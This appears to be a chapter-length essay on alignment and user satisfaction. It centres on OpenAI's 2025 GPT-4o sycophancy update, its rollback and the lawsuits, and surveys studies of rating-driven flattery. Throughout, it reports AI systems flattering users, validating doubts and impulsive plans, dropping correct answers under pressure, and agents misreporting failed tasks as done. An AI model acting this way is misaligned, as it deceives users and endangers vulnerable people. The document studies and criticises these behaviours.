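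## Alignment as what users themselves reward: the GPT-4o update of 2025

ChatGPT users know what their own prompts mean, unlike the raters OpenAI paid in 2022. By April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

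### Clicks, choices and return visits

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which answer they choose when ChatGPT shows two side by side, and how they use the product. These signals differ from a paid rater's comparison in several ways.

| Signal | Who judges | What they know | When they judge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
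| Rater's comparison | A paid worker, usually not the author of the prompt | The prompt and all the competing answers | During a work session, with nothing at stake | Often detailed guidelines |
| Thumbs up or down | A user who bothers to click | What they meant and why they asked, but only one answer | Usually just after reading | None |
| Choice between two answers | A user to whom ChatGPT offers the choice | What they meant, and both answers | Before acting on either | Only to choose |
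| Return visit | A user who is not trying to judge anything | What ChatGPT has been like so far | Hours or days later | None |

A user who asks about a business plan knows what they meant, but they are asking because they don't know whether the plan works. OpenAI could instruct its raters to put truthfulness first, but it can't direct what users reward with their clicks in the same way.

Thumbs data also leaves out everyone who doesn't click. Suppose 1,000 users get praise for the loss-making plan and another 1,000 get a candid answer. In the first group, 60 click thumbs-up and 10 click thumbs-down, while in the second, 30 click thumbs-up and 40 click thumbs-down. The approval rate among users who click is then 86% for praise and 43% for candour, but 93% of each group don't click at all. Some users who got the candid answer may have fixed their figures without clicking anything.

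Users who return have had longer to find out whether the advice was good, but people also come back out of habit or loneliness. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more. But a company that measured success by return visits would count these users among its best results.

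### From release to rollback

OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o since putting it into ChatGPT in May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The April update combined changes to memory, the freshness of the training data and the use of feedback, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the shorter of its two posts about the episode, OpenAI describes thumbs data as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so perhaps only the separate reward signal was new.

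OpenAI first tested the new model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Neither kind of test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it, and the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

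OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to look for, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It says it released the update because of the positive signals from users, and it later called the release "the wrong call".

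The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, users' feedback and its own checks that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

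OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user with a bad business plan might lose more from being encouraged to quit their job that afternoon than from being told the plan was brilliant.

OpenAI described its remedies as steps to "realign the model's behavior", and wrote that it puts significant weight on "aligning model values with people's welfare". It used "realign" for undoing a change that its test users had liked, so in these posts, at least, alignment does not mean pleasing users. But other users were complaining loudly by then, so the episode can't show whether OpenAI would have called the model misaligned if everyone had kept liking it.

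### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI was in a position to know what it had changed, how the tests came out and why it released the update, and it reports these things without qualification. It is more cautious about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused it together. It believed these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

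The shorter post, published a few days earlier, was more definite: OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback, and GPT-4o became overly supportive and disingenuous as a result. Neither post identifies the main reward signal, gives the weights of the signals or reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs data. Such an experiment would be the most direct way to find out how much that data mattered.

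OpenAI's suspicion is plausible, as some arithmetic with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer to the business plan 1 point above praise, while the thumbs signal scores praise 3 points above candour. If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total weight, candour leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

Candour leads by 0.2 at a share of 20%, but praise leads by 0.2 at 30%. If the penalty for drift is as weak as InstructGPT's, training can make the model produce praise almost every time, even with a lead this small.

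With the same numbers, two changes could each pass a test alone but fail when combined. If a change to memory adds 0.3 points to praise, candour still leads by 0.7 without the thumbs signal. With the thumbs signal at 20% and no change to memory, candour leads by 0.2. With both changes, praise leads by 0.1, and a model that had usually been candid may start to flatter.

### What employees told The New York Times

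Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their investigation, published in November 2025. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The version that did best was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI had mentioned "usage patterns" in its own account without saying which ones mattered. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company had begun tracking how often people used the product. He said this was controversial because researchers had cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

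The investigation also describes the internal warning in more specific terms than OpenAI's post does. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This may be compatible with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But it suggests that some staff had correctly identified the problem and that the company gave more weight to its metrics.

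Once everyone had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

The A/B test may have missed this reaction because the people who complained had different tastes from the average person in the test. Users may also have tired of compliments they enjoyed at first, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An average can also hide a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. That is about 560,000 people among 800 million users, but only seven in a test of 10,000.

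According to the investigation, teams at OpenAI examined HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. This explanation is more definite than the company's published account, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how the teams tested it.

The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called it more balanced, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the flattery that people had complained about most, but hundreds of millions of users still had a milder form of it.

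### The lawsuits

Several lawsuits now allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to please people at the cost of their safety. Their claims cover much more than the version that was available for a few days in April. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that month, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. His family's suit, filed in August 2025, alleges that OpenAI put continued engagement and session length ahead of the user's safety, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

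Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The plaintiffs' lawyers treat the model's sycophancy, memory for intimate details and human-like manner as design defects. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve of the California cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. That August, the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

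In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

State governments have since sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and that they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed more private suits that week and expects them to join the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

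These are all allegations. In the rulings described here, the courts decided how and where cases will proceed, but did not find that sycophancy harmed anyone or that OpenAI is liable. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to review terabytes of the company's data, which might show how much weight OpenAI gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. The new model was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation.

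Some users protested that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and people protested again when the company retired it in 2026.

By most measures of user satisfaction, GPT-4o had served these people extremely well. They liked its answers, came back to it and objected when they could no longer use it. Their protests are good evidence that the model mattered to them, but much weaker evidence that it was good for them, because people also miss things that harm them, and someone whose assistant always agreed with them would have trouble noticing what it had not told them.

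The protests don't show that GPT-4o harmed the protesters either. The psychiatrists' comparison was about mental health problems, and most people who missed the model may have had none. Comfort and company are real benefits. A person who calls a new model "colder" may also miss an affectionate tone without wanting to hear that a bad business plan is good. It would be more useful to ask protesters whether they still wanted the old model after seeing where it had misled them. Their answer would be close to what Gabriel calls an informed preference, which clicks and petitions don't record.

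The protests also can't show what users in general wanted, because the people who complained about flattery in April and those who complained about coldness in August were self-selected, and they may have been different people. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, blame both complaints partly on the attempt to give everyone one default personality. They propose letting users choose whether the assistant should carry out a request, think it through with them or challenge them. If a user chose to be challenged, the assistant would presumably point out the losses in the business plan.

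OpenAI has also given users more choice, mostly over how the assistant talks. By November 2025, users could select a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This should help people who only wanted a warmer tone, but it doesn't settle what a friendly assistant should do when a user is wrong.

### A faulty mix or a predictable result

OpenAI treated the episode as a failure of its process. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let personality problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and to take its expert testers more seriously. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found the earlier post thin (Willison 2025), welcomed the longer one. It reminded him of a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

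Much of the evidence fits this reading. Thumbs data has a legitimate use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The main reward signal had apparently been keeping sycophancy under control. Users helped to expose the problem, so a company that gave more weight to their later reactions might have avoided it while still trying to satisfy them. Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three families of open models had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, though it did not test GPT-4o or thumbs data.

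Anderson and colleagues regard the update as a predictable result of training for approval, "not a rare edge case". Users show approval immediately, but the outcomes that matter more for personal advice, such as whether people later regret a decision, may take weeks to appear, and the company rarely learns of them. Even if it did, it would struggle to work out which of many answers contributed to the outcome. Training therefore relies on approval, which is quick and plentiful, and a company that wants people to keep using its product has little reason to object.

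If this is right, better tests will catch flattery blatant enough to annoy people but may miss the kind they enjoy. The return to GG is consistent with that. Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that they doubted there was an easy fix and considered the problem industry-wide.

A faulty mix of signals can explain why the model changed so suddenly in April, but not why it became flattering, since a random mistake might just as well have made it curt. If OpenAI's suspicion about user feedback is correct, the model became flattering because the added feedback signal rewarded flattery.

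But a company can resist that pull, as OpenAI did when it released the less validating GPT-5 while still wanting people to return. Resisting is harder when a check for sycophancy favors one model and the count of returning users favors another. In April, OpenAI released the model that users came back to, despite a warning from its own staff. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

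## The case for measuring alignment by satisfaction

The GPT-4o episode makes it tempting to conclude that developers should ignore users' ratings. But there is a serious argument for measuring alignment by user satisfaction, and it doesn't depend on what sells. It has five premises:

1. People are usually the best judges of what they want.
2. Nobody can observe another person's intentions or interests directly.
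3. In ordinary tasks, people's ratings track their intentions and interests well enough.
4. When ratings are wrong, further feedback can correct them.
5. Any other standard lets a company override its users.

If all five are true, developers have good reason to make satisfaction their main measure of alignment, whatever they think alignment ultimately is.

### Knowing what one wants

Someone who asks an assistant to soften an angry letter to their landlord knows what the landlord has already heard and how much of the anger they want to keep. They may recognise the right tone when they read it even if they can't describe it. Kirk and colleagues call this "I know it when I see it" and give it as one reason for collecting ratings.

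Outside annotators may be a poor substitute for users in judging satisfaction. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines 5,000 user-rated conversations in which an assistant guided people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Annotators who judged such dialogues afterwards mostly agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but much less with the users (0.24). The users may have known things the transcript didn't show, such as whether the sauce had curdled. People who finished the task gave the highest scores, averaging 4.17 out of 5, so the ratings reflected more than mood. But no single feature of the conversations predicted the ratings well, and the strongest correlation was only 0.26.

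Gabriel and colleagues describe desire theories of well-being, which hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they desire. These theories give users even more authority, because each person has the final word on what is good for them. If such a theory is true, a measure of what users want also measures their interests. However, some desire theorists count only people's wishes about their life as a whole, or what they would want if fully informed, and a thumbs-up measures neither of these.

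In line with Gabriel's objections, Gabriel and colleagues report an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, which may be misinformed or adapted to poor options, are "not sufficient for robust value alignment". A rating is a more deliberate judgement than a click, but it depends on the same information and expectations. Someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer, for example, may be delighted with a vague paragraph about tenants' rights and rate it highly, and the developer will take that rating as evidence that a vague paragraph is good enough.

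What people say they want also depends on how researchers ask. When the question is general, people ask for accuracy more than anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 crowdworkers across 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the instructions, and no other value appeared in even a quarter. The instructions averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first rather than a considered list.

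People seem to like accuracy less in an actual conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one model. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to be gently supportive and a third to agree almost no matter what, and left the fourth unchanged. On a test in which the questioner kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right at the end 82% of the time, the unchanged version 60% and the most agreeable version 9%. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk to one of the four versions about policies such as a four-day working week. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 and with the unchanged version at 4.41. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy.

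This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods, because the discussions were about matters of opinion and the accuracy figures came from a separate test. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. A preference for agreement isn't always a mistake either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that people's choices often favour validation most strongly where agreeing is appropriate.

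But people can prefer an agreeable assistant without finding its advice more useful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say they chose it because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

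A person can want the truth from an AI and also want to feel understood in the moment. Both wants are genuine, and the person may be the best judge of both. But a rating at the end of a chat is likely to give more weight to feeling understood, so a developer who relies on it is in effect choosing to put that want ahead of the truth.

### Intentions nobody can see

OpenAI found with InstructGPT that intentions and interests are hidden, and hardly anyone disputes this. Satisfaction is hidden too, since a developer sees a click, a score or a return visit and infers that the user was pleased.

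If developers may infer satisfaction from clicks, they may also use other evidence to infer what users wanted or needed. An airline's records show whether an assistant changed a booking, and tests show whether a program runs. Asking the user a month later can show whether the landlord answered the letter. Developers cannot observe intentions, which is a reason to use indirect evidence but not to prefer ratings to every other kind.

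Ratings do have practical advantages. They are cheap to collect, they come from the person concerned, and they cover tasks that have no other test, such as getting the tone of a condolence letter right.

### Ratings and success in tasks people can check

Naveed and Fain's other experiment comes close to the case of the edited letter. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Each person got feedback from one of the four assistants and revised the drafts. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ detectably between assistants. A developer who chose a more agreeable version for this job would have done its users no harm that the test could measure. Naveed and Fain caution that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and a language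 model did the grading.

People can check an email by reading it, but they can't as easily tell whether an assistant has done something out of sight. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, using automatic checks, mostly of a database, to find out whether each agent had done what the customer needed. Three people, working blind, rated 150 transcripts. The agents had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of all the conversations in the sample, so a good rating carried no information about success.

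The researchers also deliberately impaired an agent, for instance by limiting how many steps it could take. Its task completion score fell from 0.66 to 0.05, while satisfaction hardly changed. One transcript that broke off mid-task got 4.6 out of 7, the highest human rating of any degraded version.

These customers were simulated, and the raters were reading about problems that weren't their own. Someone who really needed to change a flight would pay more attention and would eventually find out whether the change had gone through, though perhaps not until the day of travel. The result is therefore strong evidence against trusting outsiders' impressions of a transcript, but weaker evidence about users' own ratings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which also used simulated users, found that some successful tasks left users dissatisfied, while some failed tasks looked finished because the agent had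 misreported the outcome.

A language model was a much better judge when it was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions and instructed to put resolving the task first. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all the conversations it judged. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it has, not on how capable it is. Presumably this applies to users too, since a person who sees only the words "your refund is on its way" can't tell whether that is true.

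Average ratings for a whole model can look far more trustworthy. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between voice assistants' progress on checkable tasks and their users' satisfaction. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of more than 2,000 paid raters with scores on 160 standard tests. The models that raters preferred also did better on most of the tests, but the pattern reversed for safety and for prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. The study covered only four models, all different sizes of Llama 2, so any two qualities that improve with size would appear correlated.

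Averages can be informative even when a single rating is nearly worthless, as some invented numbers show. Suppose users give completed tasks 4.2 on average and failed ones 3.8, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that completes 70% of its tasks then averages

0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 3.8 = 4.08

and a model that completes 60% averages 4.04. No single rating could reveal a gap of 0.04, but with 5,000 ratings for each model the gap is twice its standard error, which is usually enough to detect it. Now suppose the weaker model is more charming, and this adds 0.1 to each of its ratings. It averages 4.14 and wins, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong result look more certain. Averaging removes luck but not bias.

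### Ratings and success in tasks people cannot check

Medical advice is hard for most people to check. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), lay users have few independent ways to test a recommendation. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from a site where patients consult doctors, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to judge the accuracy of the model's answers. They then showed members of the public a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers, without revealing which was which. People found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as the doctors', and many said they would follow the advice.

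In *But it sounded confident*, however, which tested AI advice about various symptoms, participants often recognised inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than a confident tone or a disclaimer did. The two experiments used different questions and different errors, so both results may be right, since some medical mistakes are more obvious than others. Shekar's group used an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't help patients spot those that remained.

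Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked experienced open-source programmers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster, as O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* recounts. The original paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), warns against assuming that these programmers represent most of the profession.

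The tools have improved since then, and METR (2026) thinks they probably do save time now. The results of its next experiment were unreliable, though, partly because more programmers refused to do half their work without AI. The slowdown finding is therefore out of date. The gap between perceived and measured time is more likely to persist, because the programmers in the earlier experiment could read every line of the code and still misjudged how long the work had taken. They may also have found the work less tiring with AI, a benefit that a rating might capture even though timing the work would not.

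### Correcting mistakes with more feedback

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence that users can cope with a biased adviser. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, asked which way each person was leaning, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the effect, 82% had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer.

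Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. When the researchers made their chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Weaker evidence suggested they were also less keen to use it again. If satisfaction drops when flattery goes too far, a developer who tracks satisfaction should notice and pull back. Users' complaints about GPT-4o prompted such a correction in April 2025, though the earlier A/B test had suggested that users liked the update.

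Naveed and Fain found a similar limit. Their two sycophantic assistants got no better ratings than the ordinary one, which already sided with users 72% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral. Only the accuracy-first assistant was rated lower. Users seem to like roughly as much agreement as current products give them, perhaps because companies have tuned the products to please them, or because people have grown used to it. Feedback may then keep a model from becoming much more flattering, but it would also make it harder to move the model towards candour.

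Feedback can correct only the errors that somebody discovers. A patient who follows bad advice may recover anyway and rate it highly. If the user is mistaken, feedback can even push a model away from the right answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models with patients who were mistaken about their own diagnosis. In one condition, models lost between 11 and 32 percentage points of accuracy after three turns, although the newest free models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the least sycophantic. The study tested pressure within a conversation, but training on the same patients' ratings would presumably have the same effect.

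Kirk and colleagues also raise two technical doubts. The order in which a model receives feedback can change what it learns, and a correction in one area may not carry over to another. For example, a model that has learned to answer Holocaust deniers may not be able to answer someone who denies that vaccines work.

### Overriding the user

The last premise concerns power and explains much of the argument's appeal. A company that trains its assistant to serve people's real interests has to decide what those interests are. Gabriel and colleagues note that anyone who lists the ingredients of a good life must explain who gets to write the list and whether they may disregard a person who disagrees with it. They expect developers to keep facing the question "Who gave you the right to decide?" They also consider a system misaligned if it unduly limits a user's freedom for a collective goal. Kirk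 and colleagues consider it dangerous for small, independent groups to make moral judgements that affect a whole society.

These are good reasons to distrust a company that claims to know best, but an assistant can be judged by a standard other than satisfaction without overriding anyone. Respect for people's authority over their own lives is, if anything, a reason to tell them the truth. An assistant can point out that a user's business plan loses money on every sale and then, if the user still wants to resign from their job, help write the resignation letter. The user still makes the decision, with more information than flattery would have given them.

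Measuring alignment by satisfaction still leaves the company with power, because it chooses whose ratings to collect, when to ask for them and how much weight they get. Letting users set the standard before they see an answer would be a better way to defer to them. Many already think in terms of such standards. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction they can't express by choosing between two answers.

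Other people matter too, but only the user rates the assistant's answers. An assistant could fill the letter to the landlord with invented legal threats, and the tenant might be delighted. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people who consulted agreeable AI about their conflicts with others became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred it.

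One answer is to let users have their way within limits. Gabriel and colleagues trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. They quote a similar formula from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called for "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break", followed by user choice. This rules out the invented threats but leaves the tone of the letter to the tenant. It also means that satisfaction can't be the whole standard, since the bounds have to come from somewhere else. Gabriel and colleagues want them to come from fair public deliberation, and say that developers currently settle many of the principles in private. Altman's formula is also about what users choose, which isn't the same as what pleases them, since someone can choose a strict tutor and be annoyed by it every day.

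Users also disagree with each other. In the instructions Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read, some people wanted an AI to behave like a human, while others objected to this. They also disagreed about guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say or do. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, deferring to experts or being willing to voice unpopular views. If 60% of users like a human manner and 40% dislike it just as strongly, the human manner gets the higher average rating, and the 40% get an assistant they don't want. Letting each user choose would settle this disagreement but not the one over guardrails, because some guardrails protect people other than the user.

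### A narrow meaning of "aligned"

Some of these objections are weaker if alignment never meant moral goodness. Under a narrow definition such as Christiano's, an aligned AI tries to do what a particular person wants, whether or not the result is good for the world. An AI that helps a tenant bully a landlord could be fully aligned in this sense, and we would blame the tenant, or the company that allowed it.

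Defenders of this view mainly argue that people will probably use AI as they use money, which most people spend mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. An AI devoted to the general good would find few buyers, because someone who hires an assistant usually wants it to work for them, not for humanity. Many people dislike animal suffering but eat meat, and an AI that served them faithfully would help them buy meat. Such an AI might obey the law and ordinary moral rules, as selfish people do, without being exceptionally good. Calling it aligned with "human values" would suggest that a technical success had solved a moral problem.

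Defining "aligned" as satisfying users makes it a more modest claim and therefore easier to test. But the word sounds like praise, and a company that has met this narrow standard may feel it has met all its obligations.

Another approach keeps the word "alignment" but distinguishes three targets. An AI aligned with **task preferences** writes the poem or fixes the program in a way people like. An AI aligned with **human values** follows the moral standards people already hold, which differ and may be mistaken. An AI aligned with **idealised values** follows the standards people would hold after careful reflection. People might find those standards hard to accept now, as many people in medieval Europe would have found tolerance of homosexuality.

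On this account, companies will mostly build AI that satisfies task preferences. They can easily collect people's opinions of a poem, and customers will pay for good poems, but nobody knows how to collect comparable ratings for a just society. An AI could satisfy task preferences completely and leave war, animal suffering and the abuse of power unchanged.

The two approaches largely agree about what AI is likely to do, but differ over how much the word "alignment" should cover. The threefold distinction is more useful to customers, who can ask which target a company means. Neither approach defines alignment as user satisfaction, even in its narrowest form. If an assistant falsely tells a traveller that it has changed their flight as they wanted, and the traveller believes it, they are satisfied even though the assistant has not made the change.

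### Definition, main measure or evidence

The five premises can't support defining alignment as satisfaction, because they depend on alignment being something else. They include the claims that ratings track people's intentions and interests, and that feedback can correct ratings when they are wrong. If alignment were satisfaction, ratings would have nothing to track, and a sincere rating could never be wrong.

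Satisfaction is defensible as the main measure of alignment for a limited range of tasks. The user must be able to see the result, experience most of its consequences before rating it, and be the main person it affects. Softening a letter, suggesting a recipe and choosing between a brisk and a chatty tone often qualify. Even then, a developer comparing two models should check that users don't prefer one just because it is more charming. Medical advice, large programs and bookings in someone else's database usually don't qualify, and AI agents are doing a growing amount of this kind of work.

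User satisfaction is almost always some evidence that a response is good, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the user could judge. If a user has closely read a letter that a model helped them write, a high rating is good evidence of the letter's quality. A high rating for a diagnosis shows that the patient found it convincing, but a developer would still need a doctor's opinion or the patient's later health outcome to know whether it was right.

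## The case that satisfaction as a target produces sycophancy

Many researchers think chat models became sycophantic because they were trained to get good ratings from users. A hospital could create a similar problem by paying doctors according to their patients' ratings. If patients give better ratings to doctors who agree with them, the hospital will gradually end up with more agreeable doctors. Collecting the ratings without tying pay to them would do little harm, because the hospital would only get a slightly distorted picture of its doctors.

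The argument has four premises: people reward agreement when they judge answers, reward models learn this preference, training against a reward model strengthens it, and a capable model can learn to win approval without helping. Each premise has some evidence, but they may explain less of the sycophancy in current models than people often assume, because much of it appears before developers train on preferences.

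### Whether people reward agreement

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants that are now outdated. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers investigated whether that feedback had contributed to the sycophancy.

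They took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful, and had GPT-4 label each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

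Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, but this analysis could not tell whether the users' beliefs were right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore had a language model judge the user's claim as well as the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

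| User's claim | Anthropic's helpfulness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct claims of fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, so the overall preference for agreement is weak. It also depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Community Alignment aims to capture diverse values, and its annotators, drawn from five countries, slightly preferred answers that challenged a mistaken moral claim. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own prompts as ordinary users do, strongly preferred answers that agreed with such a claim.

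Rewarding agreement can produce sycophancy even when the agreement is warranted. If most of the claims in a dataset are correct, raters will rightly reward answers that agree with those claims, and a model may learn to agree with claims in general.

### What agreement does to people

Rewarding agreement is a more serious problem if agreement harms people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models side with users and what happens when they do. Stanford's report on agreeable AI and personal advice is based on this research.

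The researchers gave 11 models requests for advice and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, among answers that clearly took a side. They report that models did this "49% more often" than people. The figure almost certainly means percentage points, because the paper's charts label each model with its difference from a human baseline. On general advice questions, the baseline was 39% and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A 48% relative increase would have given only 58%. The 87% leaves out many noncommittal answers, since the typical model clearly took a side on only 885 of 3,027 questions. On 2,000 posts to a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

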